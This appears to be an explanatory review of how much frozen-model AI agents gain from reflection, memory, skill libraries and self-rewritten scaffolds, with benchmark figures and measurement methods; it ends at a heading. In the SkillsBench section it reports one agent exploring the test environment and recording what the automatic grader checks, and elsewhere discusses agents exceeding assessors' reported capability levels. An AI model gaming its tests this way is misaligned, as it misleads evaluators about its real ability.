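# How much AI agents gain from memory, skill libraries and rewriting their own scaffolds

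## What does it mean for an agent to improve while its model stays frozen?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, ordinary software carries them out, and the results return to the model until a task is done. People use agents to repair software, operate websites, play games and search for better algorithms. The language model, called the base model, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets in training. Updating the weights afterwards takes a lot of data and computing power, so most agents run on a frozen model, whose weights don't change as the agent works.

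An agent can still get better at its work while its model stays frozen. It can keep a record of earlier attempts, write lessons for itself, collect procedures that worked, or rewrite the program around the model. Research on these methods began to grow quickly in 2023 and goes by several names, including self-improving agents, self-evolving agents and continual learning. The central question is how much more the same model achieves with this accumulated material than without it.

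### How an agent works

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model's parameters, or weights, paired with a scaffold, which comprises the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many writers call the scaffold a "harness". The model is stateless, meaning that it receives a text, produces a continuation and retains nothing from the call. An agent on its fortieth step can use what it found on its third only because the scaffold saved the finding and put it into the text for the fortieth call.

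An agent runs in a loop. The scaffold combines the instructions, the task and the history so far into a text, and the model writes the next action. Software executes the action and returns an observation, such as the contents of a web page or an error message. The scaffold adds the observation to the text and calls the model again. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including its actions, observations and outcome.

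*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. The agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then walks to desk 1, where the list of objects includes both a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug but then goes looking for a lamp at desk 2, which has none. It twice issues the command to use the lamp, nothing happens, and the attempt fails. The scaffold then asks the model to comment on the failure, and the model writes a short paragraph noting that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the next attempt should start there. With this paragraph in its input, the agent succeeds in three actions by going to desk 1, taking the mug and switching on the lamp.

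The same weights produced both attempts, but the model had one more paragraph to work from on the second. A second attempt can also succeed by luck, so Shinn and colleagues let a comparison agent retry without reflections.

### Why behaviour can change when the weights do not

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that writes and revises its own procedures, starts from the premise that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. The paper puts this in a formula. Let s be the situation, a an action, M the memory and c one item stored in it. The probability that the agent takes action a is then

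π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over all items c in M.

The term p is the probability that the frozen model produces a when its input contains s and c. The term μ is the retrieval rule, which gives the probability that the scaffold picks item c. Learning changes M and can change μ, but p stays fixed.

Suppose a model takes the right step 20% of the time without a useful note in its input and 70% of the time with the right note. If retrieval finds that note in 80% of cases, the agent takes the right step with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, three times the original rate with the same weights. A misleading note, however, can push the rate below 20%. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) read through the memory of a web-browsing agent and found many misleading notes that recommended calling an API in an environment that offered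 only a browser.

Besides supplying the model's input, the scaffold determines which actions are available and how software interprets what the model writes, as Ren and colleagues point out. A model that garbles a long file when its tool makes it rewrite the whole file may do well with a tool that replaces one line. The improvement in this case comes from the code that handles the model's output.

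### Five things that can accumulate

The paragraph about the desk lamp is a reflection, which is advice the model writes after looking at its own failed attempt. Shinn and colleagues kept only the last one to three reflections, because the models of the time could take in little text. The agent used these reflections when it tried the same task again. Later methods carry lessons over to different tasks. ReasoningBank, one of the two methods that Ye and colleagues re-tested, extracts short general insights from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. Researchers use the term "consolidation" for rewriting trajectories into shorter, general lessons.

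An agent can also keep the trajectories themselves. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with deliberately obscure conventions. A column named "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. The simplest system tested leaves the whole history of queries and answers in the model's input. Once an early query reveals that electronics prices are in cents, that evidence stays in the input for every later question.

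A skill is a reusable procedure. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent plays Minecraft by writing small programs. When a separate call to the model confirms that a program has achieved its purpose, the agent stores it with a description of what it does. One stored program is craftStoneShovel(). For each new task, the scaffold retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and the model can combine them into longer programs.

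An agent that rewrites its scaffold code changes its own program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent propose changes to its own source files, tested each new version on programming tasks and kept an archive of versions that still worked. The starting agent's editing tool could only show or overwrite entire files. The agent later rewrote the tool to show chosen lines and replace chosen strings.

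A database of candidate programs accumulates answers to a single problem. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known case, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data. A programmer supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator. The system draws programs from the database, the model proposes changes, the evaluator compiles and scores the results, and the system returns only the best correct programs to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the evaluator is ordinary code that runs a program and returns a number. The database has a limited size, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how the system ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity to decide which to delete. Success here means a better program for one problem, so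 it is hard to compare with a rise in the share of tasks solved.

These kinds overlap. Ren and colleagues define a skill broadly enough that a tool, a workflow or a memory entry can hold one. There is also some disagreement about what counts as accumulation. Ren and colleagues reserve self-improvement for changes meant to outlast a task, which excludes the temporary state of a run, such as a growing dialogue history. Asawa and colleagues treat a growing history as state like any other, provided it carries over from one problem to the next. Their convention is more practical for measurement because it covers anything an agent takes from earlier problems into later ones.

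### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of test suites:

- ALFWorld sets household chores in text, such as finding, moving or chilling an object; Shinn and colleagues ran 134 environments covering six types of task.
- WebArena has 812 tasks on websites, among them a shop, a discussion forum, a map and a code-hosting service.
- SWE-bench Verified is a human-filtered set of problems from real Python projects, which the agent must fix by editing the project's code.
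- Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Python, most of which call for a solution in a single file.
- AppWorld sets errands across simulated everyday apps, which the agent operates through code; its main score, as *Memory Tax* (2026) explains, credits a task only if every automatic check on the result passes.
- ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule; the third version, ARC-AGI-3, measures how well an agent picks up skills inside a new interactive environment.

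### How to measure a gain

A rising score over a sequence of tasks is weak evidence of learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. A high score is no better, since a strong model may reach it without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run every system twice. In the stateful run it works through the problems in order and keeps what it has accumulated. *EvoWeave* (2026), a paper on agent memory, spells out a protocol of this kind: memory starts empty, tasks come one at a time, and whatever the agent writes after one task is available in all later ones. In the stateless run the same system meets each problem from a fresh start. The gain on problem t is the difference:

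gain(t) = stateful reward(t) − stateless reward(t).

A problem's difficulty for the system affects the reward both with the accumulated state and from a fresh start, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the contribution of that state. In the database task, the reward is the unused share of a budget of 15 queries. An agent that needs 9 queries from a fresh start earns 0.4. If it needs only 3 when it can draw on earlier questions, it earns 0.8, so the gain on that question is 0.4. The gain is negative if the accumulated state lowers the reward.

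Summed or averaged over all problems, this is the absolute gain, and for success rates its unit is the percentage point. Relative gain divides the absolute gain by the baseline score. The share of errors removed divides it by the baseline's failure rate. Normalized gain divides it by the headroom, the distance between the baseline and the best possible score:

normalized gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward).

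When the maximum score is 100%, the share of errors removed equals the normalized gain. Asawa and colleagues take normalized gain from education research, where Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare physics courses whose students had started at different levels.

Two results show how much the measures can differ. The self-rewriting coding agent of Zhang and colleagues rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-benchVerified. Its final score is 2.5 times the baseline, but its normalized gain is 37.5%, because it gained 30 of the 80 points available. Ye and colleagues added ReasoningBank to a web agent, and its WebArena score rose from 54.8% to 56.3%. That is 1.5 of the 45.2 points available, a normalized gain of 3.3%. With three runs with ReasoningBank and three without, they could not distinguish the gain from chance (p = 0.23).

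*Memento-Skills* reports its improvements both in percentage points and relative to the baseline. The gain is 13.7 points, or 26.2%, on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and 20.8 points, or 116.2%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These figures imply baselines of about 52% and 18%.

| Comparison | Baseline | Final score | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Normalized gain |
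|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting coding agent, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points | 150% | 37.5% |
| Web agent with a memory of lessons, WebArena | 54.8% | 56.3% | 1.5 points | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Skill-writing agent, GAIA | about 52% | about 66% | 13.7 points | 26.2% | about 29% |
| Skill-writing agent, Humanity's Last Exam | about 18% | about 39% | 20.8 points | 116.2% | about 25% |

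The skill-writing agent's relative gain was more than four times as large on Humanity's Last Exam as on GAIA, but its normalized gain was slightly smaller. Relative gain makes any method that starts from a low score look better. Normalized gain magnifies noise when the baseline is close to 100%. From a baseline of 95%, a single point gained by chance counts as a fifth of the possible improvement. Readers can calculate both measures from the absolute gain and the baseline.

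### Which baseline?

All of these measures depend on the baseline, which researchers have a good deal of freedom to choose. Zhang and colleagues began with an agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and kept it "intentionally lightweight" so that improvement would show clearly. Their final agent scored 30 points higher. They also compared it with the best open-source agent whose result the SWE-bench team had reproduced. That agent, which people had designed, scored about as well on the same tasks, so the gain over it is close to zero. The self-improving agent did 30 points' worth of engineering for itself but added little to what people had already built.

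ReasoningBank reported that memory raised the success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. Ye and colleagues, using a newer model and a better scaffold, reached 55.3% on the same tasks without memory. Adding memory gained them 1.5 points on the full benchmark, or 3.3% of the headroom (the gap between the baseline and 100%), compared with 7.2 points, or 13.5%, in ReasoningBank. Because the gain also shrank as a share of the headroom, a lack of headroom cannot be the whole explanation, though the model, scaffold and task set all differ between the two experiments.

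Systems are also hard to compare with one another because each has its own stateless baseline. Asawa and colleagues therefore report a second score that measures every system from the same starting point, GPT-5.4's stateless result. An agent with a notepad, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, captured 18.2% of its own headroom but scored only 3.5% on the common scale.

For anyone who relies on a capability assessment, the relevant baseline is the level the assessors reported. The elicitation gap is the difference between that level and what later users, or the agent itself, can get out of the same model. Suppose assessors had tested a model with a well-built scaffold and reported 45%. An agent that then climbed from 20% to 50% by rewriting its own code would exceed their figure by five points. If they had tested the bare two-tool agent and reported 20%, they would have missed the full 30-point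 gain.

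## How much do agents gain by reflecting on failures and trying again?

Reflexion, the method behind the desk-lamp example, has the model criticise its failed attempt in writing before it tries again. To measure how much the criticism helps, researchers need to know how many tasks the agent would have solved by trying again without it.

### The method and its first results

An evaluator judges each attempt, often with just a pass or fail. After a failure, the model uses the trajectory and the verdict to write a criticism of the attempt. The scaffold then resets the task and starts the agent again with this text in its input. This repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. The evaluator can be a model, a fixed rule or a comparison with the right answer. Shinn and colleagues used different evaluators for different kinds of task.

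Shinn and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-3 on ALFWorld's 134 household tasks, with 12 trials. In the main experiment, a hand-written rule declared a failure when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With reflection, the agent solved 130 tasks. A comparison agent without reflection stopped improving after six or seven trials, and the researchers report a 22-point advantage for reflection. Both agents could retry, so extra chances alone do not explain the gain.

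Shinn and colleagues tested agents on 100 questions from HotPotQA, whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and let the agents retry until they had failed three times in a row. GPT-4 with a search tool rose from 39% to 51%, and GPT-4 with the relevant text already supplied rose from 68% to 80%. Retrying without reflection solved none of the questions that the agents had missed at first, although the model sampled its answers with some randomness. In one comparison, agents that saw a reflection gained 8 points more than agents that saw only the record of their last attempt, so the written criticism itself seems to help.

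The most famous result comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions that a model must write from a description. The agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its program against them and reflected if a test failed. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. The baseline was a single attempt, so the 10.9-point gain includes the effects of testing and retrying as well as reflection. Shinn and colleagues separated these effects only on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in a single attempt, 60% with tests but no written reflection, and 68% with both. The 8-point difference is only four problems, which is thin evidence for the reflection step.

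The method did not always help. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving on 100 shopping requests. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without reflection.

### What the failure signal is worth

The ALFWorld rule uses only the agent's own log, so any deployed agent could apply it. But the benchmark also helped by signaling when a task was complete and letting the scaffold restore the room before every new trial. Deployed agents can't always undo a failed attempt, for example after emailing the wrong customer.

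For HotPotQA, the signal came from comparing the agent's answer with the true one. The agent was told when it was wrong but never saw the correct answer. Outside a benchmark, a user with an open question can't provide this signal, because they don't know the answer.

Agents can write their own tests in deployment, but wrong code can pass them. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The agent accepted these wrong programs and stopped, and it scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the 80.1% of a single attempt. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests on the Rust problems but kept the reflection, the score fell to 52%, eight points below the baseline, because the agent kept editing programs that had been right.

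*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these gains depend on access to the correct answers. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop, as in Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The experiments used HotPotQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions).

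| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

With the answer key, the score cannot fall, because the model keeps every correct first answer and retries only the wrong ones. Even random guessing would then raise the score on a multiple-choice test. Without the key, the models had to find their own errors, and they did this badly. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. None of the six comparisons shows a gain, although some of the differences are small. GPT-4's loss on CommonSenseQA, for example, was four questions out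 of 200.

Huang and colleagues attributed another published gain to the wording of the first prompt. Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own output, had raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, but its review step gave the model clearer instructions than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

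These experiments tested reasoning without new outside information, so they do not contradict the ALFWorld result, where the agent learned from its environment where objects were and which actions had no effect. However, they make the HotPotQA gains a less reliable forecast of what a deployed agent would achieve.

### The same budget spent on fresh attempts

Code is a friendlier setting, because running a program produces real feedback. Reflection still costs money, and the same money could buy more attempts. Suppose a fresh attempt at some task succeeds with probability q, attempts are independent, and tests can recognise a success. Then n fresh attempts succeed with probability

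1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a fresh attempt has a 20% chance of success (q = 0.2) and a reflection uses as much compute as an attempt, then one reflection plus one retry uses as much compute as two fresh attempts. If those two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. Reflection is therefore the better use of compute only if it raises the retry's chance of success from 20% to more than 36%.

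Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones. The model wrote several drafts, ran each against the full set of tests, and then explained and repaired the ones that failed. The baseline was the same total number of programs, all written from scratch. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4 with ten drafts and one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh programs. The best setting solved 8% more problems than its baseline, which is a gain of less than 8 percentage points. Counting programs favours repair because it leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations, but the overall pattern was the same when they counted tokens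 instead.

Generating many different drafts helped more than repeatedly repairing a few, presumably because one of them was more likely to be nearly right. Accurate diagnosis also mattered, and GPT-4 was worse at finding bugs than at fixing them. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs. Repairs based on the programmers' explanations passed the tests 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for repairs based on GPT-4's own. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers.

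Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared Reflexion and two other coding agents, LDB and LATS, with very simple baselines on HumanEval. One baseline, "warming", calls the model up to five times, raising the randomness of sampling slightly each time, and stops when a program passes the problem's example tests. Over five runs on all 164 problems, the best of the three agents was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS, which searches through many candidate solutions, cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new agent with warming on HumanEval.

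This removes most of the support the 91% figure seemed to give reflection, but it does not prove that reflection is useless for programming. GPT-4 already solved about four in five HumanEval problems at the first attempt, so no method had much room to improve on that. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. Olausson and colleagues found larger relative gains on harder problems, up to 34% for GPT-3.5 on competition-level ones, where the baseline is low.

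### A retry control on long tasks

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and most of their coding problems fit in a single function. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) ran a retry control with newer models on 231 browser tasks they designed, with a median length of 15 steps. The agent first attempted each task without memory. If it failed, it tried again, either with nothing new in its input or with a short helpful memory added. Both kinds of retry used the same one-bit signal that the first attempt had failed, so the difference between their results measures the effect of the memory's content.

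| Model | First attempt | After a plain retry | After a retry with helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 12.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 25.1% | 53.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 14.8% | 43.2% |

The plain retry added 2.0 to 2.7 points, while the retry with memory added 19.7 to 31.2. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 5.6 for the plain retry, but its results table does not support that figure.) Part of this gap comes from a weak control. Chen and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, so a second attempt without new input largely repeated the first. Choosing tokens with some randomness avoids this problem, and a plain retry done that way might have solved more tasks.

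A larger reservation is that the agent did not write its own memories. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted each one from the task specification, and people reviewed it, so the drafter had access to the correct path before the agent took a step. In one family of tasks, the memory even included a value the agent needed. In one such task, the agent must find a customer's fourth-quarter orders. The dashboard shows only a general order figure, so the agent has to open the customer's page and filter by quarter.

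This family accounts for much of the benefit. In a related experiment where the memory was available from the first attempt, Qwen3.5-27B solved 71 more of the 231 tasks than it did without memory. The published percentages imply that 42 of those 71 came from this family of 57 tasks. On the remaining 174 tasks, the gain was about 17 percentage points, compared with 31 across all 231. The same calculation gives a gain of about 12 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 21 for Gemma-4-26B on those 174 tasks.

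An agent could plausibly have written some of these notes after its own failure. In one kind of task, for example, an agent that closes an issue without first choosing a label gets an explicit error, which it could turn into the right advice if it reflected competently. An agent can learn much less from a failed attempt if it took a wrong turn early and never saw the page with the answer. The gap of 18 to 29 points between the two retries is therefore better read as an estimate of how much good advice helps these models than of how much their own reflections would.

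Notes that language models write from experience have done less well. Chen and colleagues gave agents stored reflections in the style of Reflexion on 684 WebArena tasks. Success fell by 1.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and rose by 0.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. The agents reused stored notes rather than retrying a task they had just failed, so the result is only indirect evidence about reflection.

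In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Reflexion as a baseline for a new memory method and found a familiar mix of gains and losses. With a frozen Qwen2.5-14B, Reflexion raised success on held-out ALFWorld tasks from an ordinary agent's 46.3% to 67.2%, but lowered the average score on WebShop from 41.8 to 25.2. They also tested 2,785 individual lessons that the model had extracted from its trajectories under the new method. For each lesson, they returned to the decision behind it and compared the model's preferences with and without the lesson in its input. Most lessons hardly changed what the model was inclined to do next, and some made it more likely to repeat an action it had itself marked as a mistake.

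### When reflection beats a plain retry

ALFWorld suits reflection unusually well because objects stay in place between trials. A lamp found on desk 1 in a failed attempt is still there in the next, and an agent without that fact tends to repeat its mistake. Reflection has less to add on short programming problems, where the description already contains most of what the model needs. A fresh program takes little compute and often avoids the old bug by chance, and running tests identifies one that works. In the matched comparison with GPT-4 on APPS, reflection ranged from slightly worse to 8% better than fresh attempts. WebShop also calls for varied attempts, because the agent must try quite different searches, and Shinn and colleagues found that reflection did not help there.

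Reflection is therefore worth doing when the failed attempt revealed something a fresh attempt would probably miss, the model can work out what that was, and there is a reliable sign that the attempt failed. When the model has only its own judgement to tell it whether it failed, the 2023 experiments give no reason to expect a gain, and keeping the first answer was safer.

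## How much do agents gain from a library of reusable skills?

While a reflection helps an agent with the task it has just failed, a skill should also help with later tasks, because the agent stores a procedure and loads it whenever a similar job comes up. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, was an early example. It stored a program only after checking that the program had worked.

### How Voyager builds its library

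Minecraft has no set goal, so Voyager first prompts GPT-4 to propose a task that is new but not too hard. The prompt lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed. Wang and colleagues call this process the automatic curriculum. In a desert, for example, the agent might harvest sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, and the scaffold runs it in the game. The game returns messages, such as a note that sticks require two more planks, and the code interpreter returns errors. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after seeing the error. After each round, the scaffold calls GPT-4 separately to check from the agent's state whether the task is done and, if it isn't, to suggest how to complete it. If four rounds fail, the agent moves on to another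 task.

The scaffold stores each program that passes the check and indexes it by an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general plan, and the scaffold retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest in meaning to that plan and the latest feedback from the game.

### What the library added in Minecraft

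Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. It also made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT. But none of those agents was designed for Minecraft. AutoGPT lacked Voyager's curriculum and self-check as well as its library. ReAct and Reflexion had to pursue the open-ended goal without a curriculum and never made a wooden tool. Measuring the library's contribution requires comparing Voyager with a version that has no library. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds over three runs.

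| Milestone | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond tool | never | never | 102 (one run of three) |

The agent keeps nearly all of its fifteenfold speed-up without the skill library. The library starts to help with iron tools, but with only three runs and a spread of 7 to 11 rounds, the difference could be chance. The diamond tool result comes from a single successful run.

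Wang and colleagues also put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. The library mainly made Voyager faster, cutting the rounds it needed per task from between 26 and 36 to between 18 and 21. Its successes rose only from 11 of the 12 attempts to all 12. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

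Other parts of the design mattered more for exploration than the skill library. Without the library, the agent's discoveries levelled off late in the run. Without the self-check, it found 73% fewer items, and with a random curriculum it found 93% fewer. Models judged their own reasoning badly in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but checking is easier in Minecraft, where the inventory shows whether the agent has a tool. The self-check still failed sometimes, for example by not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

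### From game programs to skill packages

In 2025, SkillWeaver and Agent Skill Induction applied the idea to websites by having agents write and reuse programs for web tasks. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) count such web skills among the forerunners of the format that most agents now use. Anthropic introduced this format in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if it thinks the skill will help.

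In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million such skills in public collections, including some duplicates. Most consist of a single file. To find out whether skills help, they assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering, each with an automatic test.

### SkillsBench: human-written and self-written skills

SkillsBench tests agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent receives only the task. In the second, it can also open curated skills written by people. These skills can teach a method for a class of problems but must not contain the answer to the task, and the task instructions never mention them. In the third, the agent has to use skills that the same model wrote.

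Curated skills helped all 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The average pass rate rose by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, a normalized gain of 25.5%. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the curated skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and includes code to fit it, and agents given the skill passed 68.5% of the time.

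This average is probably higher than most users would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter of their quality ratings. Curated skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases by leading the agent to use a heavier method than the task needed. Skills of standard length raised scores by 21.5 points, while the longest, most exhaustive ones raised them by 0.7, although only five tasks had skills that long.

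Li and colleagues tested self-generated skills on three of the 18 combinations. They gave a first session the task, an empty skill folder and Anthropic's skill for writing skills. They instructed it to write something that would help with this type of task and told it, "Do not solve the task directly." A second session then attempted the task with the new skills but no access to the first session's reasoning.

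| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Li and colleagues read a sample of the records to find out why the self-generated skills did so badly. In one task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model had written, as a "critical gotcha", that the file was in millimetres, and had built a conversion into its script. In both later attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it, and the answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill contains a warning against this assumption. In another task, the Claude Code agent spent so much of its run writing the skill that it never delivered a solution.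 The clearest success came from a kind of leak, because the model had explored the test environment and listed the page elements that the automatic test would check.

These cases don't fully explain the size of the loss. In 10 of 12 records from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the self-generated skills. An unopened skill can't mislead an agent, so if this were typical, both agents should have scored about as well as they did with no skills. Missing trials could account for at most one point of Codex's loss and three of Gemini CLI's. Li and colleagues chose the records for their extreme results, so the share of unopened skills may be quite different across the benchmark. The records are good evidence that self-generated skills can do harm, but weaker evidence that they typically lower an agent's score by ten points.

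### Why an earlier version found a smaller loss

An earlier version of SkillsBench reported an average loss of only 1.3 points from self-generated skills. The most likely reason for the difference is a change in procedure. The old task format allowed only one continuous session, and Li and colleagues replaced it so they could separate writing a skill from using it. An agent that does both in one session keeps everything it learned about the task while writing. Under the new procedure, it has that knowledge in the second session only if it saved it in the skill file and opens the file. The models and the task set also changed, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure.

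Two other experiments support this explanation. Tao and colleagues had agents write their skills during the test attempt itself, and scores fell by 2.6 points on 83 SkillsBench tasks. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) did much the same with investment tasks, such as building a portfolio or estimating losses under stress. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, self-generated skills raised the average score by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of these episodes, so failing to open them can't explain the poor result. They also used about twice as many tokens as agents without skills.

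Curated skills raised the average score in the same experiment by 16.2 points, close to the SkillsBench figure. But this overstates the benefit of the skills themselves, because the curated package came with finance software that agents in the other two conditions didn't have. The score rose from 0.247 to 0.719 on the simplest portfolio problem, which a working optimiser can mostly solve. It didn't rise when the task was to extract figures from company filings, for which agents already had a suitable tool.

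### GRASP: keep an edit only if it passes a test

The self-generated skills in these experiments were used without being tested first. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent write skills, but tests each change before keeping it. In its main benchmark, MedAgentBench, an agent must look up patient data and enter orders on a medical records server.

The agent starts with an empty library and works through a batch of 48 practice tasks. A model sorts the failures by cause, such as a missing date filter, and proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill. The system then tries each edit on up to 36 other practice tasks, half of which the agent had failed earlier and half of which it had passed.

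Because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, the system first reruns these tasks with the current library. Let F₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that now pass, and R₀ the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. F and R are the same counts with the edit in place. The system considers an edit only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

The system then applies the qualifying edit with the highest score. Suppose the current library gives F₀ = 3 and R₀ = 2. An edit with F = 9 and R = 2 qualifies, with a net improvement of six tasks. An edit with F = 12 and R = 3 has a larger net improvement of eight, but the system rejects it because it breaks one more previously working task than the current library does.

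This procedure raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from 40.6% to 88.8% on new tasks of familiar types. That increase of 48.2 points is 81% of the largest possible gain. Moll and colleagues then removed or altered the test. The last column shows the standard deviation across three to five runs.

| Version | Score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% | 3.9 |
| One proposed edit at a time, always applied | 40.1% | 11.3 |
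| One proposed edit at a time, tested first | 73.4% | 23.1 |
| Four proposed edits, all applied | 63.5% | 3.9 |
| Four proposed edits, one applied at random | 67.2% | 10.2 |
| Four proposed edits, the best applied if it passes | 88.8% | 5.8 |

Unvalidated skills helped when the model proposed four edits at a time, but not when it proposed one. With four proposals, the unvalidated library beat the agent without skills by 23 points, so Moll and colleagues' conclusion that unvalidated skills are no better than none holds only with one proposal. Validation added about 33 points with one proposal and 25 with four.

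The extra computing power doesn't explain the effect, because a version that ran all the same trial tasks but ignored the results and applied an edit at random scored close to the untested library. Rejecting edits that broke old successes also helped, since the score fell 7 points without that rule.

The test alone was not enough for other methods to match GRASP. Moll and colleagues added it to five rival systems, most of which accumulate notes or rules. With one proposal at a time, the rivals' scores on familiar types of task rose by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but the best reached only 69.4%. Their scores on unfamiliar types of task did not improve. GRASP can rewrite and delete skills, and its final libraries held only five skills on average.

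GRASP's gains also varied with the setting. On MedAgentBench, the other four models improved by 17 to 40 points. On a harder version of the benchmark, gpt-oss-120b gained 15.8 points, but GPT-4.1 gained nothing, mostly because long searches used up its eight permitted actions. Outside medicine, gpt-oss-120b rose from 23.3% to 51.7% on ALFWorld and from 20.7% to 41.3% on WebShop, the simulated store where Reflexion had failed to improve. Scores on open-ended operating system tasks rose by only 0.9 points, which is within the noise.

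### Skill∞: beating the human-written skills

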